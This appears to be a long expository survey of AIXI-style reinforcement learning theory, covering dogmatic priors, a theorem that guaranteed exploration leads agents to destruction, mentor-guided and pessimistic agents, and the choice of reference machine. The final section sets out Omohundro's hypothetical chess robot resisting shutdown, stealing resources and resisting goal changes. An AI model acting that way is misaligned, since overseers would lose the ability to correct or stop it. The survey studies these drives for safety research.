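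The 2015 result on imitating policies also applies to Thompson sampling with little change. Under a dogmatic prior for any computable policy π, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the first draw has a 99 percent chance of picking the hell environment, in which case the agent follows π for 90 steps. Those steps carry 99 percent of the discount weight, so the agent's value at the start is within about 0.02 of π's in every environment. Its Legg–Hutter score is therefore close to π's, even if the agent later learns to act almost perfectly.

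Inq can be slow even with a good prior. To finish a ten-step expedition, it must decide ten separate times to continue, each time with a probability of at most 1 in 1,100. Unless its reward-seeking choices or other expeditions happen to involve the same actions, Inq completes any given attempt with a probability of at most about 4 in 10³¹.

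## Why guaranteed exploration is dangerous when mistakes are permanent

BayesExp escapes a dogmatic prior because it explores to gain information, and disobeying the prescribed policy would reveal whether hell is real. If hell is real, the agent learns this by entering it and can never leave.

In the 2015 paper that presented the dogmatic prior, Leike and Hutter objected that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that an action leads to hell, and it has nothing else left to learn. Trying the action would yield about 0.011 bits of information on average. If the threshold for exploring at step t is 1/√t bits, BayesExp takes the action by about step 7,700. AIXI with the same beliefs would never try the action if it could get a reward of 0.5 per step by staying put.

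Asymptotic optimality doesn't measure the loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could still do from where it is. If the action leads to hell, an agent that takes it at step 7,700 earns nothing from then on, while an agent that stays put forever earns 0.5 per step. Both agents pass even the strong test in that environment.

### The 2015 debate about how much to explore

Readers of the 2015 proofs encountered the same problem on LessWrong, where Stuart Armstrong had posted a summary. Armstrong saw one remaining encouraging result: an agent that keeps exploring will, if it survives, arrive at the right beliefs regardless of its reference machine. He thought an AIXI-like agent that better balanced exploring and exploiting might be what people needed.

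A commenter objected to the words "if it survives" because an agent that reaches the right beliefs regardless of the machine has to try every course of action at some point, including ones that would kill it or destroy the universe. It could survive only in a world where nothing it did could be fatal. The commenter preferred an ordinary maximiser of expected reward with a prior that was better than merely universal, so that it would explore where a sensible person would.

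Armstrong then suggested looking for the minimum rate of exploration that an agent needs. The commenter answered with an example in which two theories of physics, P1 and P2, fit every observation so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if P1 were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable P1 is, which depends on the prior because no observation bears on it. With a fixed rate of exploration, an agent would be just as likely to run the experiment whether P1 had a probability of one in ten or one in a trillion.

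Armstrong replied that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory, and that a good rate might be easier to find than a prior that makes the agent explore well. But a prior can make an agent bolder after some observations and more cautious after others, which a single rate can't do. Armstrong accepted that the two approaches would differ in practice.

The third proposal was the training phase. Its critic argued that an agent with a good prior wouldn't need one, while a bad prior, such as one that favors blowing up the sun, could still be bad afterward. Training would help only with a prior that reliably becomes good after a known amount of forced exploration, and nobody had proposed such a prior. The proposal's defender answered that even an AI with the right prior would start from a distorted version of it, because it would still be uncertain about pure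 logic and mathematics. The defender wanted the AI to learn under guarantees that don't depend on a prior while it was less intelligent than a human, and to switch to Bayesian planning later. That way, it would experiment while it was too weak to cause much permanent harm.

The argument for a better prior assumes that one exists. The commenter who called for "the right prior" was apparently Wei Dai, whose earlier post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* describes the difficulty of choosing one. Before any observation, there seems to be no reason to favor one possible world over another, yet they can't all have equal weight. One answer the post considers is that the weights express how much a person cares about each world. On that view, a prior could be right for a particular person without being correct in any wider sense.

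Nobody in the discussion disputed that exploration is fine when mistakes aren't permanent. Google's Atari-playing agent could press buttons at random because the game restarts after a loss.

### An agent that tries everything

In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved a precise version of the commenter's objection. Their central lemma is about situations, meaning conditions on the history that a program can check, such as "the agent is next to the red button". If a situation occurs infinitely often, then for any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps in a row from that situation infinitely many times. The lemma needs one assumption about the true environment, discussed below.

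Suppose that the agent can earn at most 0.6 per step and has pressed the red button three times with no effect. It never presses the button again, although it keeps walking past. Now define a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth press and gives reward 1 forever after it. Because the agent never makes that press, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. But in the second environment, every time the agent stands next to the button, it could get a value of 1 by pressing it and instead gets at most 0.6. This gap of at least 0.4 keeps recurring, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment, and the definition requires it to be so in all environments. The same argument rules out stopping after any finite number of presses.

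The argument extends to longer plans by induction on their length. Suppose a plan has two steps, pressing the button and then pulling a lever. The agent presses the button infinitely often, and each time it is one action away from completing the plan. If it completed the plan only finitely often, there would again be an environment in which one more completion led to heaven.

This reasoning is close to that of Orseau's theorem, where it counts as a failure that AIXI stops exploring and so misses a reward that begins later. The agent here never misses such a reward, but it must keep checking everything.

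### From trying everything to destruction

An event is accessible infinitely often if there is a recurring situation, a computable policy, a number of steps k and a fixed probability ε > 0 such that following the policy for k steps from that situation brings about the event with a probability of at least ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy from that situation infinitely often. Counting only attempts that don't overlap, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after n of them is

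$$P(\text{not yet}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n \to 0$$

If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on each attempt, the probability that it still hasn't happened is at most 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and at most about 0.005 percent after 10,000. So with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible.

The theorem is named "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat" after one possible event, the agent's own destruction. The proof applies equally to other events, such as a fire in the building or the death of a bystander, provided that some computable plan would continue to have a fixed chance of causing them. The agent doesn't have to want the event or think the plan is promising.

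One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent that keeps coming across high places must eventually test such a possibility.

Agents designed for low regret in ergodic problems were already well known to fall into traps in environments that contain them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, because past losses do not count against the agent, but meeting it still leads to the agent's destruction.

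### When heaven is out of reach

The lemma assumes that in the true environment, no sequence of actions brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. This assumption is called No Heaven. The proof needs it because the reward the agent imagines after the fourth press has to be better than what it already gets. If the agent earned 1 per step anyway, it would lose nothing by ignoring the button.

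The assumption can hold even when maximal rewards occur infinitely often. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth, its value never rises above about 0.94. The assumption therefore holds, and the agent must keep trying everything.

An agent's operators could put it in "heaven" by giving it near-maximal rewards forever. If the agent could recognise this, it could stop exploring without losing its guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy. It also wouldn't protect the known agents, because BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all keep trying everything even when heaven is available.

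For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the theorem is slightly weaker, because it covers only situations that recur regularly, meaning that they take up a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. A cliff edge that the agent passes once in every thousand steps meets this condition. If the agent passes it only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the theorem doesn't apply, because under geometric discounting the average value lost by never jumping there tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can therefore leave a danger alone if the danger becomes rare enough, but not if it keeps meeting the danger regularly.

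### What "incapacitated" covers

Under the theorem, the agent can still survive if its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. For a person or an autopilot, they argue, losing every means of self-destruction implies a huge loss of ability. For example, mental hospitals take even pens away from some patients, and restrictions that strict leave a person able to do very little.

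The theorem doesn't depend on this argument about the real world. Its formal definition of "inaccessible" is broader than the word "incapacitated" suggests, because it requires only that no plan offer a fixed chance of destruction within a fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent's engineers improve its protection after every accident, so that the nth attempt at self-destruction succeeds with a probability of 1/(n+1)², whatever the method. The first attempt succeeds one time in four and the tenth less than one time in a hundred. Multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt gives exactly 1/2, so half of such agents survive even infinitely many attempts. They count as incapacitated, though they may be free to do anything except destroy themselves. So would an agent with so many backup copies that wiping them out takes longer every year.

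The theorem shows that an asymptotically optimal agent can't avoid a danger forever if the danger stays the same and within reach. It does not show that every surviving agent is helpless. A person can live beside a cliff for a lifetime and never jump, because they judge it unwise. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually jump, though the theorem doesn't establish when.

Cohen and colleagues also leave the definition of destruction open on purpose. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Either definition would cover an agent whose original machine had stopped working while a copy kept running elsewhere, and some people would deny that such an agent had been destroyed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a reader with doubts define the event as any history that would make that reader answer yes to "Does it seem like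 this agent was destroyed?" The theorem also holds for that event.

### How much the theorem matters outside the theory

In a forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen concluded, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended having a person or another trusted party explore instead.

One reader doubted that the result applied to ordinary life. The agents in the theorem must do well in every computable environment, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without checking so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that a good policy exists for the true environment and that one could follow it. But he said that people are only pretty sure about physics, and that more realistic uncertainty does force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.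 Slowing down science in dangerous fields would be one way to choose safety.

The lemma depends on an environment where the next press of the button leads to heaven. A smaller class of environments might exclude this one, which would reduce how much checking the agent needs. An agent that considered only worlds with fixed laws could stop pressing after a while. But this would protect it only from dangers it can learn about without being destroyed, and someone would have to choose the smaller class.

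Guaranteed exploration also has no deadline, so a fatal mistake may come late or early. Inq may almost never complete a given ten-step plan by exploration, so it could survive for a very long time near a danger that takes ten steps to reach, but it would also learn very little about other plans of that length. BayesExp may take a fatal action early, as the one at step 7,700 shows.

Another reader asked why the paper did not recommend Bayesian optimality, the property that AIXI has. Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring seems reasonable given their theorem. But Cohen answered that little can be said about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends on the prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior (the 2015 result). AIXI probably balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does,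 but it is not guaranteed to find the right balance.

Readers also looked for a guarantee between the two and had trouble finding one. One commenter noted that requiring a strategy to do well across environments weighted by their plausibility leads back to maximising expected reward under a prior. The commenter suggested comparing an agent with the best member of a class of strategies too simple to contain the perfect answer, but couldn't find a natural class. Even the class of fast programs includes one that picks the perfect answer by luck.

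Engineers have developed more practical precautions. Some engineers let a driving system explore in a simulator, some penalize risk, and some allow only actions that will probably let the agent return to where it was. An agent under this last restriction gives up asymptotic optimality, because the best policy may begin with an irreversible step.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. Most of the time it acts like AIXI and maximises expected reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a human, and observes what happens. It has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, both with finite entropy.

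The hard part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee considers mentoring sessions of every length m, including sessions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. It defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \sum_{k < m} \min\left(1,\ \frac{\eta\,\text{IG}_{m,k}}{m}\right)$$

where IG is the information it expects to gain from an m-step session begun k steps ago, and η is a constant. (Early in life, k can't exceed the agent's age.) The weights for sessions of one, two and three steps add up to 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and the total over all lengths is 1, so β is a proper probability. Inq's rule has much the same form, but Inq counts what it could learn from the most informative actions, whereas Mentee counts only what it could learn by watching the mentor.

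If the effective horizon is bounded and the mentor's true policy is among those that Mentee considers, two things hold with probability 1. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \left[V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0$$

The first result holds because there is only a finite amount to learn, which is also why BayesExp and Inq explore less and less. Once there is little left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn. It can also predict what its own policy will earn. If its own policy were worse, Mentee would predict this and change it.

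An agent that always deferred would also match the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better.

A mentor can free Mentee from a dogmatic prior. If the prior predicts that leaving the corner of a maze leads to hell, the mentor only has to leave the corner once to show that it doesn't. A false expectation of high reward is harder to correct. If Mentee expects a high reward for blowing up the sun, a sensible mentor will never test this, and Mentee may do it on its own. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee might still destroy itself while exploiting because it has generalised badly.

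Such a disaster would not violate the guarantee either, because the guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, compares values from the agent's current position. A mentor who took over in hell would also earn 0.

### Mentee in a gridworld

The test used the same software, discount and planning limit as the earlier gridworld experiments, but added real traps to a 10 by 10 grid. Each tile had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap, and a trapped agent received −30 at every step forever. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, so one step in a trap cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. An agent that steps onto five untested tiles has about a 67 percent chance of hitting at least one trap.

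The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee started without this information and gave equal weight to 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentors, one for each way of assigning a set of permitted directions to every tile.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it went back to dispensers the mentor had merely wandered across. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 percent of steps.

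Mentee had a large advantage in this comparison because its mentor knew where every trap was, while its rivals had to find the traps by stepping on them. The experiment is better evidence for the other half of the claim, that an agent can learn from a mentor whose only skill is avoiding disaster and then outperform that mentor.

The mentor can be mediocre at earning reward but must not cause the kind of disaster that people are worried about. This has to hold in every situation Mentee hands over, including strange ones that Mentee itself has created. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. An existing agent that people already trust would also do. Although the rate of deferral tends to zero, the theorem gives no time after which the mentor is no longer needed.

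Other researchers have proposed letting a human watch and block dangerous actions. This is better if the human can recognise every danger in time. But a person may not see that a long, unfamiliar plan is dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Cohen made a similar distinction when a critic argued that such a system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. He replied that the mentor only needs to act safely.

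### Pessimism and asking for help

One way to guard against a false belief like the one about the sun is to make the agent pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter described such an agent in 2020. It keeps a set of the most plausible world-models and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. If even one model predicts disaster from blowing up the sun, the agent won't do it. A more pessimistic agent keeps a larger set. Given an assumption about the models it considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. Such an agent would hardly explore, so it too defers to a mentor. Its value also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while the rate at which it defers tends to zero.

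Pessimism resembles a dogmatic prior put to good use. In both cases, the agent keeps to familiar behavior because departing from it might lead to disaster. The dogmatic agent follows an arbitrary policy chosen in advance, while the pessimistic agent expands its range of behavior as its mentor shows that more things are harmless.

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning takes a stricter approach in a simpler setting, where the world has finitely many states and the agent can see which one it is in. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action only if it has already seen the mentor take that action in the same state. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. Regret counts losses from the start, so falling into a trap would count against the agent under this guarantee, but not under Mentee's. The method can't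 be used in AIXI's class of environments, where the agent may never be in the same state twice.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's objective is the product of these payoffs. It may ask a mentor for help a limited number of times.

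Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is consistent with the theorem about Mentee, which asks for help less and less often, because that theorem doesn't guarantee that Mentee will avoid catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn by standard methods when nothing was at stake, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

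*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model of catastrophe and reduces the problem to a standard form of active learning, in which a learner chooses when to ask for the right answer. It also explains why the usual standard for learning algorithms, that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, is too lax here. An algorithm with a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds loses only 0.001 per round, which is excellent for a game of chance. But if each round carries an extra 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the agent almost certainly won't survive them all. Total regret therefore has to approach zero as the planned number of rounds increases.

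The agent is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does, but even a careful mentor may not be good enough over many rounds. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with 99.99 percent probability in each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one, and an agent that copied this mentor perfectly would do no better.

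## The search for a natural reference machine, 2010 to 2026

A mentor can correct an agent that wrongly expects an action to be harmful, but a better prior might prevent the mistake. The reference machine determines the prior, so several researchers have looked for a natural machine, or at least for a rule that excludes unnatural ones. Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that the machines behind their dogmatic and indifference priors should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define "natural" without simply listing the machines to exclude.

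### Machines that simulate one another

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010), the most ambitious attempt to find a natural reference machine, begins with two universal machines. If s is the result of a million fair coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so when it runs random bits as a program, it prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and treats whatever follows an initial 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. It is also universal, but it prints s with a probability above 1/2.

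Both machines are universal, though the second looks rigged. Müller noticed that they differ in how easily they simulate each other. The rigged machine can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs a copy of s, about a million bits, to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to simulate.

Müller based a measure of this on the fact that a machine that has read part of its program behaves like a different machine from then on. The rigged machine, for example, behaves exactly like the ordinary one after reading a 1. He imagined a random walk among universal machines in which a coin toss supplies each bit, unless only one of the two bits leads to another universal machine, in which case the walk takes that bit. The walk can go from the rigged machine to the ordinary one in a single step, but it can return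 only if about a million coin tosses each give the required bit.

Suppose that in the long run the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started. These shares, μ(U), would form what mathematicians call a stationary distribution. One could use them to average the probability of a string over all universal machines:

$$P(s) = \sum_U \mu(U)\, P_U(s)$$

Nobody would then have to choose a machine. But Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. His proof uses a chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The walk therefore leaves the chain with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, and the probability that it never leaves is

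$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots \approx 0.289$$

More than a quarter of the walks that start at M₁ never return to it. Since every universal machine can simulate M₁, walks that start at other machines can also fail to return to their starting point, and the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compared the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

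Another of his proofs shows why changing the rules of the walk is unlikely to help. Renaming the outputs of all machines at once, for instance by swapping 0s and 1s, preserves the pattern of which machine simulates which. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string and its renamed version the same probability. But each string has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to more than 1 unless they are all zero.

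Renaming corresponds to describing the same physical state in a different way. Someone can describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two resulting strings have different complexities. Müller argued that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine faces this ambiguity and must therefore fail.

The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines. For example, if every machine in the set resets to one particular machine whenever a certain ten-bit string appears in its program, the walk keeps returning to that machine, whose share is at least 1 in 1,024. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and renaming all the outputs gives another set that works equally well.

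A follow-up note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also titled *Stationary algorithmic probability*, pointed out that Müller's walk penalizes machines that are hard to simulate but not machines that are bad at simulating others. Some natural changes to the walk get around the chain M₁, M₂, M₃, but a draft from the workshop proved a more general negative result. One commenter thought these proofs require too much symmetry, since the world needn't look the same to someone who starts from a needlessly complicated machine. An easy way to give up the symmetry is to make the walk jump back to one chosen machine half the time. The walk then settles into a stationary distribution, but the result resembles ordinary Kolmogorov complexity on that machine.

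Müller's theorem is about the probabilities of strings, so it concerns prediction. An agent's reference machine has the same ambiguity, because someone has to decide which bits stand for which actions and percepts.

### Short translators in both directions

A more modest approach is to start from a trusted machine and accept only machines that are close to it. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator in each direction, so that each machine can run the other's programs with few extra bits. This should make it harder to rig a machine by giving very short programs to complicated, unusual environments.

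They also calculated upper bounds on the lengths of the translators for their own bad machines. Here U is the ordinary machine, K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U simulates itself, and the last column leaves out a fixed constant:

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run U on it | Extra bits to run it on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) |
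| Dogmatic prior for policy π with threshold ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) |

With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine can run every ordinary program with only 10 extra bits. Ten bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which is enough for the dogmatic prior because it makes hell about a thousand times as likely as everything else. A limit on this translator alone would therefore not exclude the dogmatic machine.

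In the other direction, the translator has to describe the dogma, so its length depends on how complicated the policy is. "Do nothing" takes very few bits. The policy that copies the reward minimizer for 90 steps uses a table with about 10²⁷ entries and might need nearly as many bits. A limit of 1,000 bits in each direction would probably exclude that policy and might well allow "do nothing". It would also exclude an indifference prior for a lifetime of a million steps, because that prior needs a million-bit pad, but probably not one for a lifetime of 100 steps.

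A stricter limit offers some protection. If both translators are at most 10 bits long, no environment's weight can exceed about a thousand times its weight on U. Suppose the environment that punishes every departure from "do nothing" has a 40-bit program on U. Its weight on any accepted machine is then at most about one in a billion, and an agent that expects more reward from acting would ignore the threat. So the rule works if the limit is well below the length of that environment's program on U.

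Leike and Hutter replied that this only moves the choice to the starting machine. Suppose someone starts from the dogmatic machine and sets a limit of 9 bits. The dogmatic machine passes because it needs no translator to run its own programs, while the ordinary machine fails because it needs a 10-bit translator.

### Is an ordinary programming language good enough?

In practice, people would probably start from a language designed for other purposes. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever with a six-line one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. After ten zeros, a predictor built on Python would therefore predict another zero, as most people would.

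One can make a similar case for agents. In an ordinary language, an environment that enforces a dogma needs extra code to compare each action with the prescribed policy and switch to hell after a mismatch. If this code takes 50 bits, the odds against hell start at 2⁵⁰ to 1 and stay there as long as AIXI obeys. AIXI would then disobey for any expected gain above about 10⁻¹⁵ of the maximum value. Legg and Veness's experiments also give ordinary languages some support, since their tests using the simple language BF ranked familiar agents sensibly.

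But this argument covers only one dogma at a time. An ordinary language also has fairly short programs for worlds that punish doing nothing, punish every second action or richly reward some odd habit. How much AIXI explores depends on the balance among all of them, and nobody has yet proved that any ordinary language gets this balance right. Orseau's theorem shows that no language can get it right in every environment.

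It is also unclear which languages count as ordinary. Neth contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, on which ten zeros followed by ones is the simpler sequence. "Gruesome" comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and the shorter description depends on which word the language treats as basic.

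The online post *Is the human brain a valid choice for the Universal Turing Machine* considers using a simulated person as the reference machine. The person is in an empty room with an infinite notebook, reads programs in English and writes down sensory data. The post argues that there is no reason to prefer a Python interpreter to this person, because a prior shouldn't depend on what we already know about physics. "The woman at the end of the street is a witch" would be a short program on such a machine, although a Python program that simulated a witch would be very long.

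Michael Timothy Bennett objects to using simplicity at all. A program's length describes how it is written, but what it does depends on the interpreter that runs it. The same ten bits can produce a harmless world under one interpreter and hell under another. Calling an environment simple therefore tells us little about it until we fix the interpreter, which AIXI's definition leaves open.

### Learning the machine from data

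Sunehag and Hutter, in *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world* (2014), accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and propose that the learner find one that suits its surroundings, on which good programs are short. Since the world isn't simple in every language, they treat Occam's razor as an instruction to look for a language in which it is, rather than as a claim about the world. Their proposal concerns agents, so the good programs include ones that act well.

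*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses a hyperprior, a prior over universal machines that gives each of them some weight. Young wanted an ideal model of machine learning. Solomonoff's predictor handles one sequence at a time, whereas a language model learns from many separate documents. In the hierarchical version, each document multiplies a machine's weight by the probability the machine gave that document. If two machines start with equal weights and one gives every document twice the probability the other does, its weight is about a million times the other's after 20 documents.

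Young also proved a bound on the predictor's loss. If the machine that generates the documents has a weight of one in a million, the predictor's total loss is at most 20 bits more than that machine's, however many documents there are. Over 1,000 documents, this averages at most 0.02 extra bits per document.

A hyperprior moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the hyperprior itself, as Young acknowledges. Someone could still put 99.9 percent of the hyperprior's weight on a dogmatic machine. Young proved that using a hyperprior produces exactly the same class of priors as before. A weighted average of universal mixtures still gives some weight to every environment, so it is itself a universal mixture and corresponds to a single machine. Conversely, any universal mixture can be written as an average of this kind, with nearly all the weight on a slightly altered copy of itself.

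The hyperprior adds a way for data to correct a poor choice of reference machine, but Young's theorems cover only prediction, where the data don't depend on what the learner does. An agent chooses much of its own data, and one that obeys a dogmatic prior never collects evidence against the dogmatic machine. The same problem could affect Sunehag and Hutter's proposal if the agent learned its machine only from its own experience. Records of another agent disobeying the prior without harm would help, for the same reason that a mentor does.

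### Approximations and Neth's dilemma

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, so any practical system has to approximate it. Neth argues that this undermines the usual defense of an arbitrary machine, which is that the choice doesn't matter in the long run because predictors built on different machines almost surely converge. According to Neth, computable approximations may fail to converge, so defenders can't rely on convergence while also citing those approximations to answer the objection that the predictor isn't computable.

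The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, the construction builds a sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable predictor therefore rules out some computable sequence, which Solomonoff's predictor never does.

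If two predictors rule out different sequences, more data may drive their predictions apart. Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and another gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a sequence of all zeros. After ten zeros, the second predictor gives a 99.95 percent probability that the next bit is 0, while the first still gives 50 percent. If the zeros continue, the two never agree. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that a predictor that gives positive probability to something another rules out must also give some probability to shared evidence pushing the two towards complete disagreement.

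Approximations would converge if one accepted only those that rule out the same sequences. But they would all exclude certain computable patterns from the start, and Solomonoff's method was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability. A referee suggested adopting the ideal predictor instead and using approximations only to calculate its probabilities, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior that it can't compute.

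Neth's argument shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that two sensible approximations will diverge. It applies only to prediction. For agents, the appeal to convergence fails even without approximation, because two versions of AIXI with different reference machines can behave differently forever.

### Neural networks as universal predictors

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate universal prediction. They generated the training sequences by running programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length and running time. A network with the lowest possible loss on this data would make the same predictions as the weighted mixture that produced it, so training pushes a network towards Solomonoff's predictor for whichever machine ran the programs. Young reports that transformers, the networks behind large language models,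 did better than the other types but worse on sequences of lengths they hadn't seen in training.

A trained network only approximates the ideal mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much this can increase prediction error. Suppose a network's expected loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the best possible. Its squared prediction error, averaged over environments with the weights used in training, then exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most about 0.69η. In a single environment with weight w, however, the excess can be as large as roughly η/w.

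A good average score is weak evidence that a network predicts well in rare environments, and the worst case comes from rare openings. Suppose the mixture assigns a sequence's opening a probability of about one in a million. A network could follow this opening with pure guesses for some 10,000 symbols and still stay within 0.01 bits of the best average loss, because it would almost never see the opening in training. But in an environment that always begins this way, its total squared error would exceed 5,000. The exact mixture's total would be at most about 14 in an environment with a weight of one in a million.

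Changing the reference machine makes some rare environments common. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng show that the change multiplies any environment's weight by at most 4 to the power c. The difference in length accounts for a factor of up to 2 to the power c, and rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 can contribute the same factor again. For c = 10 the limit is about a million. The bound on the average extra error under the new machine is of the order of

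$$c + 4^{c}\,\eta$$

With c = 10, a network's η would have to be about a million times smaller to keep the second term from rising when the machine changes. Li and Teng note that the constants don't depend on the environment or on how long prediction continues, but may be very large.

They also describe a remedy that doesn't require a natural machine. If designers devote a fraction λ of the training data to an important kind of task, the bound on the extra error on those tasks is of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however little weight the tasks had originally. With a tenth of the data, the η term is only ten times as large as with all of it. Choosing the data this way also chooses a prior, but designers can base that choice on the tasks they care about.

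All these bounds concern prediction. For an agent, as the two levers showed, even a ten-bit change can do permanent harm.

### Claims that hold for every machine

An alternative to finding the right machine is to make only claims that don't depend on which machine is chosen. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory that does this. According to the theory, what a person experiences next follows the probabilities of universal induction. A claim counts as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, provided that the machine stays fixed. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 is very likely under every universal machine.

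The theory still supports many conclusions under this rule, because the probabilities that two universal machines assign to the same string never differ by more than a fixed factor, however long the string is. By comparison, a run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as likely with a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time as with a fair coin, and that factor keeps growing with the length of the run.

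The same rule would leave much less for AIXI. AIXI eventually predicts the value of its own policy correctly on every machine. But a dogmatic machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy that earns some reward, so a claim about AIXI's behavior can hold for every machine only if it is also true of nearly all those policies.

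## Whether ideal agents have predictable drives

Many researchers expect agents with very different goals to share certain drives, such as protecting themselves, gathering resources and resisting changes to their goals. They usually argue that these drives serve almost any goal, and take the agent's beliefs for granted. But AIXI's prior can permanently determine what it believes about actions it never takes, so changing the reference machine may change AIXI's drives.

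### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for drives in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have them, and defined them as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also try to get more computing power and money for chess tutors, by theft if necessary. If someone tries to make it play checkers as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that if the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will want to stop that person permanently.

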